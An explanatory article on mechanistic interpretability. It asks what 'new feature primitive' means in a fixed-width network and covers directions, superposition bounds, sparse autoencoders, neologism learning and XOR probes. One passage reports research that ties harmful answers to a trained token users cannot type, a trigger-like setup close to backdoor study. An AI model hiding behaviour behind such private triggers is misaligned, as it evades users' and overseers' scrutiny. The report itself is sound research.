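# What counts as a new feature primitive in a network with a fixed activation space

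## What is a feature primitive, and what stays fixed?

A feature is a property of the input that an artificial neural network represents internally, such as "this is red" or "this text is in French". Mathematically, it is a function that assigns a number to every input. A feature primitive is a basic feature, one used to describe other features but not itself described in terms of them. Networks acquire features in training, but it is harder to say whether a network can acquire a new primitive once its designers have fixed the number of coordinates in each layer. This is mostly because "new feature primitive" has at least four meanings, and a network can satisfy one without satisfying the other three. Most of the vocabulary for distinguishing these meanings comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks' internal computations.

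### Activations, layers and width

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers and transforms those lists step by step. The list at one place in the network is an activation vector, h. It has d entries, where d is the width of the network at that place. Every list of d real numbers is a possible activation vector, and the set of these lists is the activation space, R^d. This space is a plane when d is 2 and ordinary three-dimensional space when d is 3.

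A typical layer works on h in three steps. First, each unit takes the inner product of h with its own list of d weights, multiplying each entry of h by the matching weight and adding up the results, and then adds a constant called a bias. Second, each unit applies a nonlinearity to its total. The standard example is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Third, each unit's result scales that unit's output vector, and the layer writes out the sum of these vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, gives the formula as W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. The rows of W₁ are the units' weights, σ is the nonlinearity, the columns of W₂ are the units' output vectors, and b₁ and b₂ are biases. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the layer adds this result to the vector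 it has read. The running total is called the residual stream, and later layers read from it what earlier layers wrote.

For example, suppose a layer has three coordinates. Let a be 1 when the input shows or mentions something red and 0 otherwise, and define b the same way for triangles. The layer stores a in the first coordinate, b in the second and nothing in the third, so h = (a, b, 0). A red triangle gives (1, 1, 0) and a red circle gives (1, 0, 0). Suppose a unit in the next layer has weights (1, 1, 0) and bias −1. It computes ReLU(a + b − 1), which is 1 when red and triangle are both present and 0 otherwise. The nonlinearity is essential because in a plain weighted sum, red adds the same amount whether or not there is a triangle. A feature's detector is the whole upstream computation, including the nonlinearity, that determines when the feature is active.

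Designers choose the width before training, and a larger model doesn't necessarily have a larger width. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models, with 20.9 billion and 116.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, mostly weights). Both have a residual stream of 2,880 coordinates. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a width of 7,168 for a model with 688 billion parameters and 61 layers. Width also varies within a model. The first layer of A.X K2 expands the 7,168 coordinates to 18,432 before it applies its nonlinearity. A writer who refers to a "fixed activation space" therefore has to specify which space is meant.

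### Directions, superposition and dictionaries

In the example, red has the representation vector (1, 0, 0), which is added to the activations when red is present. A direction is a vector of length one, and a feature's value is how far the activations extend along its direction. A later layer reads this value by taking the inner product of h with a probe vector. Here the probe vector is also (1, 0, 0), but in general a feature's representation and probe vectors can differ.

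*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear when each feature has its own direction and the activation vector is the sum of those directions, each scaled by its feature's value. This definition covers only how features are stored. The features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. For example, no weighted sum of pixels can determine whether a picture contains a triangle. Barez and colleagues list counterexamples even to linear storage and treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings. The three-coordinate example assumes linear storage.

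Directions need not line up with coordinates. In a space such as the residual stream, where no nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, we could rotate all the activation vectors, and rotate the weights that read and write them to match, without changing what the model computes. After such a rotation, all three coordinates in the example might vary with both colour and shape, although h would still stay in a plane. So the "unused third coordinate" stands for an unused direction, which someone could miss by inspecting the coordinates one at a time.

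A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, a network stores more than d features by using directions that overlap. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU. When the features were active on most inputs, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero on 80% of inputs, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

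The price of overlap is interference, the error that other active features cause in the reading of one. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, split a linear reading into its parts. If feature i has value fᵢ and representation vector wᵢ, a probe vector v returns

v·h = (v·wᵢ)fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (v·wⱼ)fⱼ,

plus a further term if h contains anything besides the features. The sum over j is the interference. Their smallest example stores two on-off features on a single axis, as h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) then recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second. Both readings are exact unless the two features are active together, in which case they cancel and h looks as if neither were present. If each is active independently with probability p, that happens with probability p², which is tiny for rare features. A linear reading does much worse, and can never account for more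 than half of either feature's variance however rare the features become. How many features a layer can usefully hold thus depends on the method of reading and on the sparsity k, the largest number of features active on any one input, and capacity bounds limit how far the packing can go.

The input end of a language model is a real example. OpenAI's two models work with 201,088 tokens (words or fragments of words), and each token has its own vector in the 2,880-dimensional space, which makes about seventy vectors per coordinate. Only one token occupies each position in a text, so k is 1 for token identity, and having more vectors than coordinates does little harm. For the more abstract features deeper inside a large model, Barez and colleagues still call superposition a hypothesis. The usual evidence for it is that single neurons respond to unrelated things, but this can also happen in networks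 that have more neurons than they need.

Researchers don't know a trained network's feature directions beforehand, so they estimate them. A dictionary is a list of directions, usually more than d of them, chosen so that each activation vector can be rebuilt as a sum of only a few. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a dictionary from a large collection of activation vectors. Its first half converts h into a long list of numbers that are mostly zero, its second half rebuilds h from them, and its training rewards accurate rebuilding with few nonzero numbers. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. A latent may not match a feature that the network uses. Shi and colleagues point out that an SAE can score well on standard evaluations while splitting one of the network's features into several latents. They also separate six strengths of claim about a feature.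 The weakest is that some decoder can predict the feature from h better than chance, and the strongest is that an explanation in terms of features predicts the results of interventions it wasn't fitted to. A new latent is evidence for a claim somewhere in that range, and how strong a claim it supports has to be argued case by case.

### What counts as a feature?

We have treated red and triangle as features so far, but we haven't settled whether "red triangle" is one too. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and found a problem with each.

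Under the simplest definition, any function of the input is a feature. This is too broad because it puts "cat plus car" on a level with "cat" and "car", even though it looks like a mixture of the two. It also doesn't explain why certain features form reliably in one model after another. "Red triangle" would be as good a feature as "red", and calling one of them primitive would mean nothing.

A narrower definition counts a property as a feature only if people can understand it. The objection is that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts how proteins fold, might rely on some chemical structure that chemists do not yet recognise, and their ignorance would be an odd reason not to call it a feature.

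Their remaining candidate defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curve detectors appear in every sufficiently sophisticated vision model, so curves qualify. Elhage and colleagues concede that this definition is slightly circular, but they wrote their paper with it in mind. They did not commit to it because they thought it important not to settle on a definition too early, and they cited Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* on how often researchers have to rethink their definitions. Their caution seems right, but it leaves anyone who wants to count primitives without a settled definition. Under this last candidate, whether "red triangle" is a feature depends on the behaviour of a larger network that perhaps nobody has trained.

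Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, come closer to the idea of a primitive. They define features as the fundamental units of a representation, which cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. A feature is not fundamental if some transformation separates it into independent patterns that occur together, or if it mixes patterns that never occur together. For example, "red triangle" is not fundamental when colour and shape vary independently, because it separates into the two. But if every triangle in the training data is red and every red thing is a triangle, nothing in the data separates the colour from the shape, and "red triangle" counts as fundamental. Whether a feature is primitive in this sense therefore depends on the data as well as on the network.

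Other writers place the feature in the activation space itself. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, defines a feature as a subspace. Barez and colleagues also require that the geometric structure predict a concept and causally influence the model's behaviour. Both usages are legitimate, but they make it easy to infer wrongly from "this direction carries the property" that "this layer detects the property". Joshi and colleagues warn against this inference with the example of refusal. If the activations at a layer predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable there, but the layer may either compute refusal or only contain something correlated with it. Treating a feature as a function of the input, separate from its representation vector and its probe vector, guards against this mistake.

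### Fixed width, frozen weights and a fixed set of functions

The word "fixed" is also ambiguous. An activation space is fixed when its width d does not change, though the weights may still train. In the example, the layer still has three coordinates, but further training can change what it writes into them and what later layers read from them.

Frozen weights are a stricter condition. A deployed model's weights ordinarily no longer change, so the mapping from inputs to activations is fixed. The activations still vary with the input. A frozen network that has only received red circles and green triangles will produce (1, 1, 0) for the first time when it receives a red triangle, with no change to any of its detectors.

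The third thing that stays fixed is the architecture, meaning the layout of layers, widths and nonlinearities. Each setting of the weights gives one function from inputs to outputs, and mathematicians call the set of all functions an architecture can produce its neuromanifold. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) proves that this set is a manifold, the many-dimensional counterpart of a smooth surface, for networks that have one hidden layer, the smooth nonlinearity tanh and no redundant units. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) explains that the neuromanifold's dimension is at most the number of parameters, whereas the space of all functions probably has infinitely many dimensions, so the architecture cannot produce every function.

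Training at fixed width changes which function in this set the network computes, and freezing the weights keeps that function the same. Widening a layer changes the architecture, and therefore the set itself. A function can therefore be in the set from the beginning and still be new to the network, in that the network computes it now but did not before. Anyone who argues that networks cannot grow primitives has to specify whether the weights are fixed or only the architecture.

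### Four readings of "new"

Suppose that the layer with h = (a, b, 0) undergoes some change, and someone announces that it has a new feature primitive. The announcement could mean any of the following:

1. A new direction: the layer now writes something along the third coordinate, which used to be zero on every input.
2. A new detector: an upstream unit has started to compute a function of a and b that no unit computed before.
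3. A new activation dimension: the layer has gained a fourth coordinate.
4. A new compositional unit: the network now stores or uses "red triangle" as one item.

A network can start using a new direction without any of the rest. If training moves red from the first coordinate to the third, so that h = (0, b, a), the third coordinate now carries a signal, but the network detects only what it detected before. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) studies such rotations as a reason networks lose old skills when they train on new tasks. If later layers keep reading along the old direction, the skill fails even though the activations still carry the feature, and realigning the probe vector can restore the skill.

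As an example of a new detector alone, suppose an earlier unit begins to compute n = ReLU(1 − a − b), which is 1 only when the input contains neither red nor a triangle. The layer writes n into the first coordinate in place of a, so h = (n, b, 0). The network now detects something new, but this layer no longer stores red. The third coordinate is still empty, and the width is still three.

Adding a fourth coordinate changes nothing by itself either, since h = (a, b, 0, 0) holds the same information as before. Engineers often start enlarging a network with a neutral step like this, to avoid damaging what the network has already learned. One method, described in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026), splits a unit into identical copies and scales down their outgoing weights so that together they contribute what the original did. In practice, the experimenters add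 a little noise so that the copies are not perfectly identical. *Successive Capacity Growth* (2026) widens an image-processing transformer by 64 coordinates at a time, along with a new attention head (a component that moves information between positions). The head's output weights start at zero, so it contributes nothing at first, and any new feature has to come from the training that follows.

The separation is hardest to see for the compositional unit. Suppose two units both respond to the words "warning sign". One writes (1, 0, 0) and the other writes (0, 1, 0). After further training, the first unit writes (1, 1, 0) alone and the second writes nothing. The activation vector h is the same as before on every input, with the same directions, width and trigger. But the weights now store the pair as one item, which the network retrieves as a whole. Conversely, a unit may compute ReLU(a + b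 − 1), and so respond to every red triangle, while no later layer uses its output.

Elhage and colleagues treat a red triangle as just the co-occurrence of a colour and a shape, which (1, 1, 0) can express. But this way of representing objects becomes ambiguous when there are two of them. If the layer also has coordinates for blue and square, a red triangle next to a blue square activates all four features. So does a blue triangle next to a red square, and h is the same in both cases. Neuroscientists call this the binding problem. Elhage and colleagues set it aside, but it is one reason a network might do better with "red triangle" as a separate item.

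## Can a fixed space gain a new direction?

In one sense, a fixed space can't gain a new direction, because every direction in R^d exists as soon as the designers choose d. The layer with h = (a, b, 0) had the direction (0, 0, 1) before any training, along with (0.6, 0, 0.8) and infinitely many others. The same holds for an untrained network with random weights, so the existence of a direction doesn't show what a network can learn.

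In the more useful sense, a direction becomes a feature's direction when something upstream writes along it whenever the feature is present, and something downstream reads the result. Both are necessary, because a reader gets no information if nothing is written, and a feature that is never read can't affect the network's output. Training can supply both the writer and the reader without changing the width. This leaves open whether a space already in use has room for another feature, and how to tell that the network has started to use it.

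### What a newcomer must satisfy

Suppose a layer stores m features linearly, and feature j has the value fⱼ, the representation vector wⱼ and the probe vector vⱼ. The inner product of a sum is the sum of the inner products, so the reading of feature i is

vᵢ·h = Σⱼ fⱼ(vᵢ·wⱼ).

The reading is exact if vᵢ·wᵢ is 1 and vᵢ·wⱼ is 0 for every other feature j. These inner products form a table with a row for each probe vector and a column for each representation vector. A new feature n adds one row and one column. The entries vₙ·wⱼ in the new row must be close to zero, or the new probe will respond to old features. The entries vᵢ·wₙ in the new column must also be close to zero, or the new feature will change the old readings. The entry vₙ·wₙ, where the new row and column meet, should be close to 1.

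No entry in the table is a product of two representation vectors, so a new feature's representation vector can lie close to an old one if the probe vectors compensate. Suppose the example layer starts to store a third feature, "striped", with value c, along (0.8, 0, 0.6), which is about 37° from red's (1, 0, 0). The activation vector becomes h = (a + 0.8c, b, 0.6c), and red's old probe vector (1, 0, 0) now returns a + 0.8c, which is wrong whenever the input has stripes. If training changes that probe vector to (1, 0, −4/3), it returns a + 0.8c − 0.8c = a. The probe vector (0, 0, 5/3) returns c. All three features are then readable, although two of the representation vectors overlap heavily. If the later layers were frozen, red's probe vector couldn't change, and the new feature would have to use a direction for which the old probe vectors return 0, such as (0, 0, 1).

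Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show how far this freedom extends in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They start with many nearly perpendicular vectors, one per feature. They then add one large vector to all the representation vectors, and add a different large vector, nearly perpendicular to everything else, to all the probe vectors. The representation vectors now almost coincide, as do the probe vectors, while each feature's own two vectors are almost perpendicular. But the inner products in the table hardly change, so every feature is still readable.

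Such arrangements need long vectors. In the striped example, the two longer probe vectors have length 5/3, so they can magnify any other disturbance in h by that factor. Garg and colleagues prove that if all the vectors have lengths near 1 and the reading errors are small, each feature's probe vector must nearly match its representation vector, and different features must lie nearly at right angles. Anyone who claims that a network has "a new direction" should still specify which vector is new. In a sparse autoencoder, for example, each latent has one vector for reading activations and another for rebuilding them. Garg and colleagues note that researchers have been unsure which is the feature's true direction, and they hold that a feature has both.

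### Interference in a space of 4,096 dimensions

Some interference is unavoidable in superposition, so what matters is how much a new feature would cause and receive. Suppose d = 4,096 and each feature has a random unit vector that serves as both its representation vector and its probe vector. The squared coordinates of a unit vector sum to 1, so they average 1/4,096. The inner product of two random unit vectors behaves like one such coordinate, so its typical size is 1/√4,096 = 1/64, or about 0.016.

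Suppose that 20 features are active with value 1, and a probe reads a different feature, which is off. The reading should be 0, but each active feature contributes about 1/64. If the signs are random, the contributions partly cancel, and the total is typically √20/64, or about 0.07. If all 20 have the same sign, the total is 20/64, or about 0.31. A feature that is on contributes 1 to its own reading, so a threshold of one half separates on from off in both cases. The typical total depends only on how many features are active, not on how many the layer stores, though storing more features creates more chances of an unlucky overlap.

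Choosing the directions more cleverly than at random could barely reduce the average interference. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives a lower limit on the mean squared interference between pairs of features, after scaling each probe so that it reads its own feature at full strength. For m features in d dimensions, the limit is (m − d)/(d(m − 1)), which is close to 1/d when m is much larger than d. Random directions come within 0.05% of it. Borobia and colleagues also examined 40 released matrices of trained directions, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the layers of a model. All were above the limit, by between 0.55% and 20%, even with the best linear readout for each matrix. Sparse autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of one of the models were within 0.65% of the limit. The excess therefore seems to come from what the real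 model had learned, although this comparison rests on a single pair of models.

A low average overlap doesn't guarantee that a new feature will be readable. Borobia and colleagues point out that a layer could reach the limit exactly by assigning the same number of features to every coordinate axis. But features that share an axis would be impossible to tell apart. A new feature's readability depends on its overlap with the features active at the same time.

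### How many features fit?

An activation vector h can contain a feature's value even when no single probe vector can read it. Garg and colleagues therefore distinguish two claims that earlier work often treated as one. Linear representation, the kind of storage assumed so far, means that h is a weighted sum of representation vectors. Linear accessibility means that every feature has a probe vector whose inner product with h gives the feature's value to within some error ε on all the inputs that matter. They asked how many dimensions each requires when at most k of m features are active.

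If the decoder can be nonlinear, on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. This is a classic result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse lists of numbers from few measurements. One decoder that achieves this finds, among all the lists of feature values that could have produced h, the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. With suitable representation vectors, it exactly recovers every list with at most k nonzero values.

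Linear decoding needs more dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that order k² log m dimensions are enough and that at least order (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. The k² arises because k interfering features can all shift a reading in the same direction. To keep their total below ε, each inner product has to stay below ε/k. Random vectors can keep all their inner products below μ if the number of dimensions d is of order (log m)/μ², and setting μ = ε/k gives order k² log m for a fixed ε.

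The lower bound must hold for every choice of probe vectors, including the lopsided arrangements described above. Its proof uses the table of inner products, which has m rows but is built from vectors with only d coordinates. This limits how closely the table can resemble one with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If d is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair whose interference exceeds ε/k. A theorem about graphs then shows that some feature has at least 2k others interfering with it this strongly. At least k of them shift its reading in the same direction, so an input that activates those k features pushes the reading past the allowed error.

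Adding a bias and a ReLU to the probe doesn't change the bound. Both preserve the order of the readings, so if the ReLU separates the inputs that have a feature from those that don't, a threshold on the inner product alone would too. The bound applies to readings that have to work for every set of k active features. Two features can share one dimension and still be readable through ReLUs, as in the example h = f₁ − f₂, if errors are acceptable when both are active.

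The number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of m, the number of features, so a layer can store exponentially many features relative to its width. In Garg and colleagues' construction, a million features with 20 active and an error of one half need about 88,000 dimensions. Doubling the number of features adds about 5% to that, but doubling the number active at once quadruples it. These figures are for storing features, and the bounds for computing new ones are different. A stored feature may also go unused, because a following layer with d₂ units has only d₂ linear probes, however many features it could in principle read.

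The 88,000 dimensions guarantee correct readings for every possible set of 20 active features, while the comfortable margins at 4,096 apply to typical sets. Suppose a million random directions share 4,096 dimensions, and we choose the 20 features with the largest positive overlap with a given feature. Their inner products with it average about 4.3/64, so together they produce interference of about 1.4, more than the feature's own signal. Such a set exists for practically every feature, but 20 features chosen without regard to their directions will almost never interfere that much.

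Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, proves a bound for this more ordinary case. The set of active features is fixed first, and the directions are random and independent of it. With k features active and no other noise, every reading is within ε of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

For a million features, 20 active, an error of one half and a 1% chance of failure, this gives about 3,100 dimensions. The bound grows with k instead of k². This doesn't contradict Garg and colleagues, because the bound applies to each set of active features separately and doesn't guarantee that one choice of directions works for all of them. Vompa also ran 40,000 simulated trials for each combination of settings, with up to 512 dimensions and 4,096 features. When failures were rare, their rate closely matched a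 Gaussian approximation.

The assumption of randomness is the bound's main weakness as a description of real networks. Training sets the directions using the same data that determines which features occur together, so directions and co-occurrence aren't independent. This can help, as when "Christmas" and "December" have similar directions and support each other's readings. It can also hurt when an input combines features unusually, as in "Christmas in July". Vompa says it is unknown how far language models rely on linear accessibility. The bounds establish that a wide layer very probably has room for a new feature, but not that training will use that room.

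### When does training use the room?

Elhage and colleagues studied this in small networks that have to compress features and then reconstruct them. For a purely linear network in which wᵢ is both representation and probe vector, the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wⱼ·wᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, the weight given to errors in reconstructing it. The first sum falls when the network stores a feature at full length, and the second rises when features overlap. In a linear network, the interference always costs at least as much as an extra feature is worth. A ReLU changes this, because negative interference is then free when only one feature is active.

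To isolate the effect, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and a single hidden dimension. They varied how often the features were active and how important the second, "extra" feature was relative to the first, from a tenth to ten times as important. For each combination, they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They found three outcomes with sharp boundaries between them: the network could ignore the extra feature, give it the whole dimension and drop the first feature, or store the two features in opposite directions.

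A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each of two features is active with probability q, independently of the other, and its value when active is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The first feature has importance 1 and the extra one has importance I. If the network ignores the extra feature and always guesses its average, the expected loss is I(q/3 − q²/4). If it stores the features in opposite directions with no bias, it makes errors only when both are active, and the expected loss is (1 + I)q²/6. For equally important features, using opposite directions gives a lower loss when q is below 4/7. If the extra feature is only a tenth as important, q must be below 0.16. At the threshold, the best representation vector for the extra feature jumps from zero to full length. Elhage and colleagues call this a first-order phase change, a physics term for abrupt changes such as freezing,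 because the slope of the best achievable loss is discontinuous there.

This is a clear case of a fixed space acquiring a feature direction in the non-trivial sense. The width is always one, and the data determine whether the second feature gets a direction. But Elhage and colleagues trained a separate network for each setting, so the diagram compares finished networks rather than showing how one network changes with its data. They also suspected that some of the geometry in their results was peculiar to the toy model. In a large language model, researchers have to test a candidate direction without knowing the full list of features or their importance.

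### Does the network treat the direction as special?

One possible sign that a direction has become a feature is that the network is more sensitive to movements along it than to movements along mixtures of feature directions. A network that computes with overlapping features should have this property, called feature-specific error correction, because it has to suppress the small false readings caused by interference while letting real features through.

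An experiment from June 2026 tested for it in six language models. The experimenters took an activation vector early in the model, rotated it by a small angle towards a chosen direction without changing its length, and measured how much the activations near the end of the model changed. Small rotations had almost no effect. At some angle the change passed a threshold, and the experimenters recorded that angle for each of two directions separately and for many mixtures of the two. Let x and y be the components of a push along the two directions, and let x₀ and y₀ be the pushes needed along each direction alone. The experimenters then found the exponent p for which the mixtures at the threshold best fit

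(x/x₀)^p + (y/y₀)^p = 1.

If p is 2, the curve is an ellipse, and after rescaling the axes a mixture needs the same push as a pure direction. If p is larger, the curve bulges outwards, and a mixture needs a bigger push. The value 2 matters because the response is then a quadratic function of the push. Superposition needs more than d directions in d dimensions, and a quadratic function can't single out that many.

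Most of the candidate feature directions were contrastive, each calculated by averaging activations over two sets of matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and subtracting one average from the other. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, 318 pairs of these directions had a mean p of 2.42. The mean was 2.28 for frequently active latents from a sparse autoencoder and 2.21 for directions found by searching for the largest downstream effect. Among the controls, random directions and the main axes of variation in the activations both averaged 2.03. Differences between randomly paired activations, which have the same statistical structure as the contrastive directions but no shared meaning, averaged 2.05. Rotating the contrastive directions towards random ones brought p steadily down to 2. In a toy network whose true features were known, p was also above 2 along those features and fell in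 the same way under rotation.

The effect is consistent but small. With p = 2.42, an even mixture of two directions needs a push only about 6% larger than a pure direction does, compared with 41% if the thresholds were fully independent. The contrastive directions are probably imperfect estimates of the model's own, which would pull the measured p towards 2. The model may instead be pushing unusual activations back towards the region where activations normally lie, without correcting individual features. Preliminary attempts to find features by searching for a high p also produced directions that didn't otherwise behave like features. A p above 2 therefore seems to be necessary for a feature direction but not sufficient.

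The test would be most informative about new directions if someone applied it to the same direction before and after training. A rise from about 2 to well above 2 would suggest that later layers had begun to treat it as a feature direction. The June experiment supports the claim that networks favour some directions over their mixtures, but it examined only finished models, so it doesn't show a direction acquiring this status.

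### A new word in a frozen model

A second test changes what is written into the activation space but not the weights that read from it. Neologism learning adds a new token to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that token's vector, while all the other weights stay frozen. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) introduced the method, which guarantees that the model's output is identical to the original's whenever a prompt doesn't contain the new word.

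In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method on Gemma-3-4B. For each of seven concepts, such as flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers, they started from the vector of an unrelated word. They attached requests like "Give me a ~concept answer" to 700 questions and trained the vector to make responses that fit the request more likely. On new questions, the trained words closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples. The word for long answers was the weakest, at 36%.

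Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the approach on Mistral 7B, where a token vector has 4,096 coordinates. Training only those 4,096 numbers cut the average answer from 303 words to 53. A new word for child-friendly answers closed 69% of its gap when used alone, but only 23% when the prompt also included the new word for short answers. Park and colleagues trained the two words separately, which may partly explain the drop. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiments, scores for prompts with two new words rose from 52% to 76% when the words had been trained on more varied phrasings.

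In these experiments, a fixed space acquires a new representation vector, and frozen layers respond to it in a specific and useful way. The later weights haven't changed, so every probe vector and every responding unit already existed. A network can therefore use an input vector that it has never received before, but the experiments don't show that the model has learned to detect anything new, because the user decides when the word appears.

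It is also debatable how new the vector is. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) describes learning a token as finding a weighted combination of existing token vectors that produces the desired predictions. Algebraically, this is hardly a restriction. A vocabulary usually has many more tokens than the space has dimensions, and if the token vectors span the space, every vector in it, even a random one, is a weighted combination of them. The description would be a stronger reason to doubt that the vector is new if a few existing tokens were enough, or if the effect of the combination were just the combined effects of its parts. We can't assume the second, because the layers that process the vector are nonlinear.

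There is better evidence that the new words mostly produce behaviour that old words can produce too. Hewitt and colleagues asked the model to describe each new word, had a second model condense the answers into an instruction, and used the instruction in place of the word. The instructions closed 83% of the gap on average, not far behind the words themselves. Single synonyms did much worse, with even the best closing only 39%. Some effective synonyms would not occur to a person. The model offered "lack" as a synonym for the word trained on single-sentence answers, and asking for "a lack answer" cut the average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary by one of the researchers, says it is still not known when models can describe such words. One result favours the new words. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word to request answers to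 which a stronger model would assign a higher probability, and it succeeded on 67% of questions, compared with 28% when they put five examples in the prompt instead.

In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) measured where new words move the activations. They were trying to tie harmful behaviour to a word that users can't type, so they needed to know whether ordinary text could produce the same internal state. In three models, they compared the residual stream after a new word with the residual stream after each of about 1,040 typed prompts. While the model was frozen, some typed prompt moved the activations 104% to 138% as far in the new word's direction as the word itself did. In two of the models, the state the word produced was also no more isolated than those produced by ordinary prompts. In the third, Qwen, it was about twice as isolated as nearly all the states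 produced by typed prompts.

After Africa and Holmes fine-tuned the models using the new word as a label for harmful answers, the typed prompts reached only 31% to 77% of the way along the word's direction, and the word's state was clearly isolated in all three models. The position of the word's vector among the other token vectors didn't predict how isolated the state became. In one model, the trained vector stayed close to its starting point, the vector of "thing", yet that model had the most isolated state of the three. So the new vector alone mostly moved activations in ways that ordinary text already could, and the clear separation appeared only when training also changed the weights that process the vector.

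## When does a network start to detect something new?

A direction can store a value, but detecting something requires a computation. A network starts to detect something new when a nonlinear step upstream begins to compute a function of the input that no step computed before. Researchers usually look for such functions by training a probe on the activations, but a probe can succeed even when no unit computes the function it reads. The simplest example of such a function is XOR (exclusive or).

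### What a weighted sum can't compute

In the layer with h = (a, b, 0), a is 1 for red inputs and b is 1 for triangles. AND is 1 only for red triangles. XOR is 1 when exactly one of the two properties is present, as in a red circle or a green triangle.

An affine readout is a probe vector's reading plus a constant, so here it has the form r(a, b) = αa + βb + c. Whatever the three numbers are, its values on the four possible inputs satisfy

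r(0,0) + r(1,1) = r(1,0) + r(0,1),

because both sides equal α + β + 2c. For XOR, the left side should be 0 and the right side 2. The four errors have to make up that difference of 2 between them, so at least one error is 1/2 or more. The constant readout r = 1/2 achieves this, which means that no affine readout does better than ignoring the input. For AND, the left side should be 1 and the right side 0, so at least one error is 1/4 or more. The readout (a + b)/2 − 1/4 achieves that bound.

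A threshold can repair the readout for AND, since only a red triangle scores above 1/2. No threshold works for XOR. Both inputs with exactly one property would have to score above the threshold and the other two below it, but then the two sides of the equation couldn't be equal. A thresholded readout can get at most three of the four inputs right, for example by computing "red or triangle", so its accuracy is at most 75% if the four inputs are equally common.

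Two ReLU units remove the limitation:

| Input | ReLU(a + b) | AND = ReLU(a + b − 1) | XOR = ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Triangle only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 |

### One new unit, ten newly readable functions

The first of those units is unnecessary. The sum a + b is never negative, so ReLU(a + b) is just a + b, and

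XOR = a + b − 2·AND.

Suppose an upstream unit computes AND and the layer writes the result along its third coordinate, so that h = (a, b, AND). The probe vector (1, 1, −2) now returns XOR exactly on every input, although no unit computes XOR.

The same is true of every other function of a and b. An affine readout of three coordinates has four adjustable numbers, and the four inputs' activation vectors don't all lie in one plane, so a readout can match any values we choose for those inputs. Before the change, six of the sixteen yes-or-no functions of a and b were exactly readable: the two constants, a, b, and the negations of a and b. The single new unit makes the other ten exactly readable too.

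The probes would have succeeded equally well if the new unit had computed XOR instead of AND. AND would then be readable as (a + b − XOR)/2, and every other Boolean function of a and b would be readable too. A successful probe for XOR therefore shows that something upstream combined a and b nonlinearly, but it doesn't identify which function the network computes. Identifying that function requires examining the upstream weights and nonlinearities, so a readable direction is weaker evidence of a new primitive than a detector is.

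### XOR probes in a language model

In January 2024, an interpretability researcher tried to refute a colleague's suggestion that a model which linearly represents two features will also linearly represent their XOR, even when the XOR has no apparent use. The results, from tests on Meta's language model LLaMA-2-13B, supported the suggestion.

The data were 1,500 statements, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", and their negations. The researcher put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each input had three yes-or-no properties: whether it started with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. For each input, the researcher recorded the 5,120 coordinates of the residual stream at layer 14, at the final full stop. The researcher trained logistic regression probes, which fit a weighted sum and a threshold,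 on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. With more coordinates than training examples, such a probe can usually fit any training labels, so only the test accuracy is informative.

Probes for XORs had perfect or nearly perfect test accuracy in every case the researcher tried, including "Alice XOR not", which has no natural meaning. Probes still found the XORs involving "not" when the researcher centred the negated and unnegated statements separately, which prevented any linear probe from finding "not" itself. Results were similar when the names came at the end, and when the inputs were random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

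As a control, the researcher shuffled the weights within each of the model's weight matrices, which destroys what the model learned but keeps their overall statistics. Probes could still find "Alice" and "not" in the shuffled model, because the same word always produces the same vector. But the probe for their XOR didn't beat the 75% accuracy achieved by detecting whether either word is present. Random nonlinear layers weren't enough in this case, so the readable XOR depended on something the model had learned.

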